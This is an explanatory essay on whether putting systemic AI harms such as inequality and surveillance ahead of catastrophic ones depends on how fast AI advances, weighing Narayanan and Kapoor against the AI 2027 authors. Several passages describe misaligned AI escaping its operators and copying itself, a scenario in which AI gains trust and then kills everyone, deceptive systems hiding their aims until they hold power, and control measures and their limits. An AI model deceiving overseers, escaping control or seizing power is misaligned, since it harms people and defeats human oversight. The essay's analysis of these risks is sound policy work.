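# Does putting systemic AI harms before catastrophic ones depend on how fast AI advances?

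## What does it mean to put systemic AI harms before catastrophic ones?

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They write that if artificial intelligence (AI) is normal technology, then risks such as inequality, job losses and mass surveillance "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". Ranking these risks above catastrophes such as an engineered plague, or AI that slips out of human control, therefore depends on a condition that is in large part a forecast of how AI will develop and spread. A reader who expects a different future can accept this conditional claim and still put the catastrophes first.

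In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) introduced Narayanan as a professor and Kapoor as a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. In a later guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they added that powerful technologies tend to have social effects that nobody foresees, and cited the harm flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health.

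According to the normal technology view, AI's effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did, with people and institutions in control. This view depends on a distinction between having a technology and using it. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which a technology comes into wide and intensive use). A company can offer a chatbot to a billion people overnight, but diffusion takes as long as those people, their employers and their regulators need to change how they work.

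### Two lists of dangers

Systemic AI harms are large, diffuse damage to society from many uses of AI together. Narayanan and Kapoor name eleven such risks: entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, and support for authoritarian rule. These harms can occur even if no system malfunctions. A hiring program may do exactly what its maker promised, but if most employers in a trade use it, they may all reject the same applicants. As a precedent, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality to fast-growing cities.

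They consider four other types of risk:

- **Accidents** are failures of a system in use, which they expect developers and deployers to prevent much as makers of other products do.
- **Arms races** are contests in which companies or governments deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight, so that careful actors lose to careless ones.
- **Misuse** is people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to write fraudulent emails or to help make a bioweapon.
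- **Misalignment** is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. Their small-scale example is a robot that someone sends to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and that steals them.

All four could in principle end in catastrophe, but most of the dispute concerns misuse and misalignment. Here, "catastrophic risks" means possible events, arising from either of these, that cause mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. One example is an AI agent escaping its operators and copying itself across the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor class as misalignment rather than an accident.

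The danger of misuse depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An AI that finds software flaws helps criminals exploit them, but it also helps the software's owners fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders often gain more. The balance can differ between fields, so an advantage for defenders in software would not guarantee one in biology.

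Neither list includes military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude it because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis, though they agree that it is a concern. Their ranking therefore covers only civilian AI, and does not assess autonomous weapons or AI in the command of nuclear forces.

The divide between the lists resembles the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risk, such as an open AI takeover, and "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI-induced harms gradually wear down a society's institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the likeness but note two differences. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what they call the current path of capitalism. They also doubt that the accumulative path leads to extinction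 or anything close to it, though they call its harms extremely serious.

### The opposing forecast

Two weeks before the essay came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that can take over the company's own research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In the scenario's summary, the multiplier is 4 when AI surpasses the best human programmers and 2,000 about a year later.

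The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and its misaligned AI gains the American government's trust, then kills everyone with a bioweapon once there are enough robots to do without people. In the other, the company slows down and solves the alignment problem, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up with power over humanity's future. The second ending is hard to classify as either systemic or catastrophic, because concentration of power is called a systemic harm but here happens within months and through a single project.

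Kokotajlo and his co-authors present this as one of many possible futures. Their most likely year was 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that adding detail always makes a story less likely to come true as written.

The scenario centres on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI. RSI comes in degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers already use AI heavily in their work. "Full RSI" means that AI does this research without people.

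The two groups' later joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if developers built and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. The AI 2027 group thought this more likely than not, with median estimates between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

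### Timeline and takeoff

"How fast AI advances" can refer to either timelines or takeoff speed. A timeline is how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, while a slow one lasts decades.

The length of the timeline and the speed of the takeoff can vary independently. If strong AGI appears only in 2060 and far surpasses every human expert six months later, the timeline is long and the takeoff is fast. If it appears in 2029 but improves so gradually that it takes until 2060 to reach the same level, the timeline is short and the takeoff is slow, and governments have three decades to watch, argue and legislate. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 strategy statement, OpenAI argued that this extra time makes a slower takeoff easier to make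 safe. It also reported that many of its staff thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four possible combinations.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that the distinction hides much of the real disagreement about AI. Many people who do not worry about catastrophe, she writes, now expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the physical world only slowly, if at all. To show how much the speed of that transformation matters, she compares three views of what would follow if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a view that Cotra calls slow, the feedback loop has to wait for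 robots and factories, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a number of years, which is still fast by the definitions above. On the sceptics' view, research speeds up modestly or merely avoids stagnation.

Timeline length and takeoff speed are distinct, but they may be correlated, though researchers disagree about how. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly judges that takeoff will probably be slower if full automation of AI research comes only in 2045 than if it comes soon. OpenAI leaned the other way in a 2023 statement, arguing that an earlier start makes for a slower takeoff because it leaves less spare computing power for a new system to exploit all at once.

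Forecasters can also revise their timelines and their estimates of takeoff speed separately. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI 2027 team, who judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of their scenario's pace, shortened their timelines slightly. They also changed their model to allow for the time it takes to train new systems, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

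### Three meanings of "more important"

Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic harms "far more important", which can mean at least three things: that these harms are larger, that additional effort should go to them, or that society should deal with them first. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the others.

One way to rank harms is by size, which is commonly measured by multiplying how bad an outcome would be by its probability, so that a 10% chance of a disaster counts for a tenth of the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. They argue that there is no record of similar past events from which to calculate the odds, and that experts' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also grant that systemic harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, while the other four types of risk could. If size meant the worst possible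 outcome, systemic harms would not come first, so their ranking has to draw on how likely the outcomes are. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it. Speed affects size mainly through likelihood. Human extinction is equally bad at any pace, but a rapid advance leaves fewer chances to catch a dangerous system early, while a slow one leaves more years for inequality or surveillance to build up.

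Where to spend one more year of a researcher's time depends on how much that year can change and how many people already work on the problem, so a smaller harm that everyone neglects may be the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on what harmful things models can do and neglects questions such as how criminals use them. They want more money for the neglected work and regard research funding as an area where compromise between the camps is healthy. Some work helps with both systemic and catastrophic harms. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they wrote that resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. Other measures could reduce one kind of harm but worsen the other. For example, keeping powerful models in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also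 concentrate the market.

The timeline matters most in deciding where to direct effort. Forethought observes that under a long timeline, such as its 2045 case, people who work on AI safety would have two more decades to gather resources and understanding, though by then the field might be crowded and good uses for their money scarce. Under a short timeline, a research programme that needs fifteen years to produce results is of little use against a danger expected in five.

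Which harm to deal with first depends partly on how long institutions need to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. After automated trading helped to cause the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. They could wait until after the harm to act because markets survived it. By contrast, regulators were slow to act on social media, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, partly because researchers still dispute which social ills the platforms' algorithms have caused. Systemic harms can therefore take a long time to address, which is a reason to start on them early even if they grow slowly.

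Takeoff speed directly affects this last kind of priority because it determines the time between the first clear warning and the point at which a remedy comes too late. If that interval is one year and the remedy takes five, work has to begin four years before the warning, when the danger still looks speculative. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the normal technology essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues this point. It disputes six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, including that society can set "speculative" risks aside and that it should not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate enough. Rejecting these two theses is compatible with thinking that inequality and surveillance are serious problems.

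## Does putting systemic harms first rest on slow progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting systemic harms first does not rest on slow progress in AI methods. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that their case for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Their argument does require AI to spread slowly through workplaces and institutions, and some of their other premises involve speed indirectly.

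They wrote the essay to state a worldview, without answering every counterargument, and they never set out the reasoning behind the ranking step by step. A reader can rebuild it from seven premises:

1. AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, not when developers build it. *Does not depend on speed.*
2. AI spreads through the consequential parts of an economy over decades. *Depends on speed, but the speed of diffusion rather than of AI methods.*
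3. Slow diffusion gives people time to notice faults and correct them, by regulation if necessary. *Depends on speed, because diffusion has to be slower than the response.*
4. People can keep AI under control without first solving the alignment problem, which is how to make a system's aims reliably match those of its developer or user. *Depends on how capable AI becomes, and on speed only indirectly.*
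5. Society can best stop misuse at the point of attack, where AI often helps defenders more than attackers. *Depends on the offence-defence balance, not on the speed of diffusion.*
6. Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, and research may show that the true risk is zero. *Does not depend on speed as defined, but the research has to come in time.*
7. Systemic harms come from people and organisations who use AI to advance their own interests. *Does not depend on speed.*

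If all seven hold, catastrophes are unlikely or preventable, while systemic harms follow from ordinary behaviour that nobody expects to stop.

### Where the decades come from

Different factors limit the speed of each of the four stages between a new method and its effect on society. Invention needs computing hardware and money, and researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention these limits for completeness, since their argument does not need invention to be slow.

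Innovation, which turns a method into a product, is slow where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little each round. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each sector, or even in each company.

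More recent measurements support this part of the account. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described his team's tests of models that three leading AI companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an AI agent gets the same result each time and whether its failures are recoverable. If an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task has the same accuracy but is nearly useless for unsupervised work.

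Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day, according to the AI as Normal Technology guide. Diffusion takes longest because it can require new laws, new job descriptions and agreement among many organisations. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

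Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric source and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came after they realised they could deliver electricity anywhere in a factory, and laid out whole factories around the production line. They also had to hire, train and supervise workers differently, and each industry learned how by experimenting.

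A better dynamo would not have sped up this reorganisation, so the example suits an argument that does not depend on the speed of invention. It is weaker evidence in other respects. AI might help with the changes it requires, unlike the dynamo, which could not help an owner redesign a factory. The 40 years are also a delay in benefits, and harms could come sooner because some kinds of misuse require no reorganisation.

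The essay's example of a high-stakes use is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been "predicting" cases that a doctor had already recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and that safety is a major reason institutions adopt these models slowly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal behaviour or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

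Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, thinks these examples belong to the 2010s. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train its doctors, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, determine the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that total included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. On this evidence, doctors have not let chatbots replace their judgement. Still, a hospital's caution about buying software does not limit what its staff do on their own, and the sepsis tool was already in use when its failings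 became apparent.

### If methods improved overnight

Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability takes 5 years to invent, 5 to turn into reliable products, 5 to win users and 25 to change how organisations work. The total is 40 years, and it would still be 35 if AI made invention instantaneous. In this sense Narayanan and Kapoor can say that faster progress in methods hardly matters. In their guide, they likewise argue that neither a disappointing model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about the normal technology view.

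This arithmetic works only if faster invention leaves the later stages as slow as before. It also seems to conflict with another passage in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The authors describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios. If it made no difference how fast AI methods improve, they could have accepted a fast takeoff and kept the same conclusions.

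The two passages are compatible if "fast takeoff" means a sudden change in the world outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would then reject it because they think diffusion is slow, and would need no further assumption about AI methods. This reading works for the economy, but not for their plan to wait until the more advanced world exists and then prepare for whatever follows. That plan is sensible only if a long time separates that world from what follows it.

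They do not say how long they expect it to be. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not usefully have tried to predict electricity, and Alexander infers from this that they have something like 50 to 100 years in mind. Institutions could observe the new situation and respond over 50 years, but probably not over 18 months. To that extent, the ranking rests on a slow takeoff. Narayanan allowed for this in his 2026 keynote, where he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future impacts very different from past ones.

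### Self-improvement and external bottlenecks

Alexander thinks the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement (RSI). He expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years of his 2025 reply, and to come out so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do no longer apply. In his account, the first adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the limits that slow a hospital or a law firm would not slow the loop. A company with superintelligent AI could then use it to get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The later stages in the arithmetic above would therefore shrink along with the first.

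Alexander also disputes the lesson of self-driving cars. He attributes the two decades of development to the large amount of data that current AI needs. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and he sees no reason why future systems should need more data than people do. The essay also predicts that automation of AI research will increase gradually, without a single moment at which RSI arrives. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, and his model has no jumps, but continuous exponential growth can still be too fast for anyone to react to.

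Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their position does not depend on this question. They doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is close, but their main argument is that it would not produce superintelligence even if it arrived, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external and a system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of medical treatments, which are hard to develop mainly because clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He also compared many tasks to forecasting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible however intelligent the forecaster is.

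This reply is convincing for limits that nature imposes. Patients don't respond to a drug sooner just because its designer was smarter. But laws, budgets and office routines are also external bottlenecks, and people can change them, perhaps because an AI system persuades them to. How much these bottlenecks slow AI's effects therefore depends partly on how persuasive AI can become. The original essay predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It predicts the same for forecasting political events, because it holds that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. Alexander accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the level of the best humans, especially since the best forecasters have improved so much since the 1980s.

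The guide adds that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external". Narayanan and Kapoor are partly predicting that institutions will slow AI down and partly, as "should be" shows, urging them to do so. An institution that ignored this advice would remove one of the bottlenecks the prediction relies on.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People lose control only if increasing capability gives AI systems more and more power and those systems then use it against human interests. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor think efforts should focus on preventing the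 first.

They list many ways to do so, most of them borrowed from other kinds of engineering:

- Auditors can test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring can alert people when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a safety threshold.
- Under the principle of "least privilege", a system receives only the access that its task requires.
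- Designers can make its actions reversible.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

The paper also predicts that businesses will want control over AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. A system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and one that takes instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained power, but the paper treats this as an engineering problem, since defenders can use AI to help detect deception and can examine the system's internals.

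None of this mentions speed, but the level of capability matters a great deal. The paper calls control tractable on the assumption that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in his own group's scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity some of the time it needs. But he doubts that control would work against something far more capable, just as a good password is usually enough to protect an email account from ordinary criminals but not from a national intelligence agency. Spy agencies use computer security but also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

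Takeoff speed determines how long control would have to suffice. If AI stays near human level for 30 years, organisations can extend trust in stages and learn from failures. If it passes through that level in a year, they will have tested their controls mostly on systems much weaker than the ones they need to control. If the controls stopped working above a certain capability level, a slow takeoff would only delay their failure, but it would leave more time to find something better.

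Control also depends on people choosing to keep it. The guide says that control without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard, and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In his keynote a year later, Narayanan considered a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He called it dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, and said that avoiding such irresponsible deployments would take hard work, policy and politics. His two statements are consistent if control is technically easy but politically hard. But then someone has to do the political work, and much of it would count as work on catastrophic risk.

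### A risk that may be zero

When Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, they mean that the uncertainty about it comes from gaps in our knowledge, which more evidence could fill. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% probability of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, so the 2% reflected gaps in the measurements, and later observations resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that number mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, such as future crises and decisions, and more data today would not do much to resolve it.

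As the two authors use the term, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because it depends on testable assumptions about how AI systems work and how people deploy them.

The asteroid comparison depends on how much time is available. Astronomers had seven years between the estimate and the possible impact. If they had discovered the asteroid a week before it was due, the risk would have been just as speculative, but waiting for better measurements would have been unwise. Similarly, whether society can safely study misalignment first depends on whether the results will arrive before the systems in question do.

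Alexander's first objection to the category of speculative risks is that it does not separate AI from nuclear war. The middle half of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the annual risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of a nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, and the same is true of an AI catastrophe. His second objection is that setting speculative risks aside leads to disasters. In early March 2020, some observers still doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a very bad pandemic, because the forecast relied on unconfirmed assumptions.

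The third objection is that several systemic harms are speculative by the same test. It matters most for the ranking because, if being speculative lowers a risk's priority, it lowers the priority of these harms too. Nobody knows whether AI will reduce social trust or increase it. Job losses are also uncertain, even in occupations where they seemed to have already happened. The 2025 essay named translators among the few workers who had already suffered substantial job losses from AI, but in his 2026 keynote Narayanan said that their employment had stayed more or less stable and that forecasters expected it to remain so for the next decade.

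Narayanan and Kapoor want to fund research on speculative risks, monitor AI use and build defences that would be useful whether or not the danger is real. Alexander acknowledges that their essay never explicitly recommends neglecting such risks, and says that he is interpreting it. The distinction between speculative and other risks is a reasonable guide to what kind of work a risk calls for, since research can settle some questions and not others, but it is a much weaker reason to put one list of harms above another.

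### Two arguments that come apart

In a clarification added to their guide in September 2025, the two authors wrote that their economic and safety arguments share a few premises but are largely different. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without solving alignment. A reader can coherently accept one and reject or remain undecided about the other.

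In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, because economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. He disagrees about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities may justify restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their case on misuse relies on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to strengthen its defences. They say it never relied on slow diffusion, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

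Slow diffusion alone does not justify putting systemic harms first, and may even count against it, because it delays mass job losses and the inequality that would follow. Someone who shares Thompson's views expects upheaval at work to come slowly but thinks a serious attack could come soon, and so has reason to put the attack first. Someone who expects AI to automate most office work within five years, but is confident that people can keep AI under control, has stronger grounds than Narayanan and Kapoor for putting job losses and concentrated power first.

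The ranking therefore depends mostly on the safety argument. Slow progress supports that argument by giving people more time to test controls, strengthen defences and find out whether misalignment is a real danger. But more time would not be enough if the controls or defences did not work.

The two arguments are also not fully separate, because both assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If that is wrong, both arguments are weakened, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation in November, keeps the economic argument that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will.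 The three founders now include the prospects of recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the subjects on which they say society needs evidence.

### Other grounds for the same ranking

Some people put systemic harms first because they doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. They think that people who predict an AI utopia or an AI apocalypse overrate the technology. If they are right, loss of control is a fantasy, and the real dangers come from how companies and governments use unreliable software.

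Faster progress threatens Bender and Hanna's case for putting systemic harms first more directly than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which allows capabilities to grow without limit. Progress so far has already weakened Bender and Hanna's case. Even Narayanan, who rejects forecasts of sudden transformation, said in his keynote that he agrees AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement. If AI systems were highly capable, Bender and Hanna's objections to how companies use them would still stand, but the pair could no longer dismiss catastrophic harms as impossible.

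In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes the inevitability of superintelligence as a narrative that technology "prophets" promote, along with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from it. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts from people who profit from them, but it does not show that the forecasts are false. Faster progress would make them harder to dismiss, even if the forecasters' motives stayed the same.

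Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and her co-authors start from harms that are already happening. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, mainly because of what future systems might do. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, published a response objecting to the letter's focus on hypothetical risks. They listed present harms, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, and held the companies that build and deploy these systems responsible.

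This ranking does not depend on how fast AI advances. Someone could expect superintelligence within five years and still hold that people who are being harmed now should be helped first. The ranking would change only once catastrophic harm was under way. But some harms are much easier to prevent than to reverse. One of Alexander's examples is antibiotic resistance, which is hard to undo now, though doctors could have limited it decades ago by prescribing less. Giving priority to present harms is therefore easier to defend as a rule about whom to help first than as a reason not to prepare for later harms.

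Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. This ordering depends on the speed of AI progress, because how urgent a danger is depends on how soon it may arrive. The commentary also cited some evidence that improvements in AI had recently slowed, but the steep rise in accuracy that Narayanan reported a year later has superseded it. Limited resources can also be a reason to put catastrophic risks first, if systemic harms already receive most of those resources. Alexander estimates that at major AI conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

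## Which catastrophic risks do not wait for AI to spread?

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan make a concession about attackers which means that slow diffusion delays only some of the dangers they list. Whether it helps depends on what each harm requires. To break into a company's network, for example, a criminal needs only a capable model and a weakness in the network.

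| Harm | What it requires | Does slow diffusion delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Thousands of employers that have reorganised around AI | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | Institutions that have handed important decisions to AI | Yes |
| Large cyberattack | One capable model, one attacker and vulnerable targets | No |
| Biological attack | One capable model, one attacker, materials, equipment and practical skill | No, though the physical steps take time |
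| Loss of control that begins inside a developer | One capable system with some way to act on the outside world | Not at the start |

Loss of control appears twice because it could happen in two ways. Companies and governments could gradually give AI authority over money and infrastructure, in which case slow adoption postpones the danger. But a system could also act against its developer's intent before any customer has used it. In AI 2027, the danger begins inside one company but becomes lethal only after robots have spread.

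### Thompson's doubts

Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, accepts much of the history in their work. Technologies normally go through a period of dangerous chaos before regulators impose order, he writes, as meatpacking and coal mining did. He adds that attackers and defenders normally compete until they reach a new balance without destroying the world, as computer viruses and antivirus software have. He doubts that AI will follow this pattern. Cars did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, he notes, but an AI that improves itself could quickly develop abilities that no earlier technology had.

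According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also argues that AI's risks are unusually hard to foresee, because even developers do not know all the dangerous abilities a new model will have. Defenders can prepare years ahead for an attack they expect, but if a company discovers an ability only when it tests a finished model, they have only from then until an attacker gets a similar model. Thompson concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

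Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures "extraordinary" to the extent that they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what criminals might do, and bypass normal lawmaking. They also doubt that the measures would work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some success because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore give defenders a few extra months, and a cheaper way to train models could eliminate even that lead.

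They would rather invest in resilience. But their objection to restrictions also limits the time for building resilience, because if dangerous abilities become widely available within months, defenders have only months to prepare. Their case on misuse therefore depends on defences improving about as fast as the models that attackers can get.

### Attack and defence in software

Cybersecurity is the easiest field to check this in, because attackers and defenders already use AI and several organisations count the results. The contest usually begins with a flaw in a program. If a defender finds it first, the program's maintainers write a patch and users install it. An attacker who finds it first can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it until someone notices. Even after a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed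 and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have already absorbed one such shock. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. They are free to download, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

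They think AI might upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. The damage from a temporary imbalance depends on what attackers can reach while it lasts. It could range from an afternoon without a shopping site, which is a nuisance, to a long power cut, which can kill people.

AI has rapidly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has also risen. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published that year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150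 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches that use AI.

The share of known flaws that attackers use matters more than the number of known flaws, since the flaws existed before anyone recorded them. VulnCheck put that share at about 1.4% in November, the same as in the first half of the year. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) reported that the share had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. He also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, so attackers were no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others. He concluded that access to advanced models was more likely to help defenders than attackers, and that the danger was real but modest so far.

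However, the number of flaws that attackers use can rise even if the share stays the same. At 1.4%, they would use about 670 of 48,150 flaws, but about 1,400 of 100,222. The data for the first half of 2026 do not show growth on that scale. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those known to have been exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. But evidence of an attack often takes months or years to emerge, so the recent totals will probably rise.

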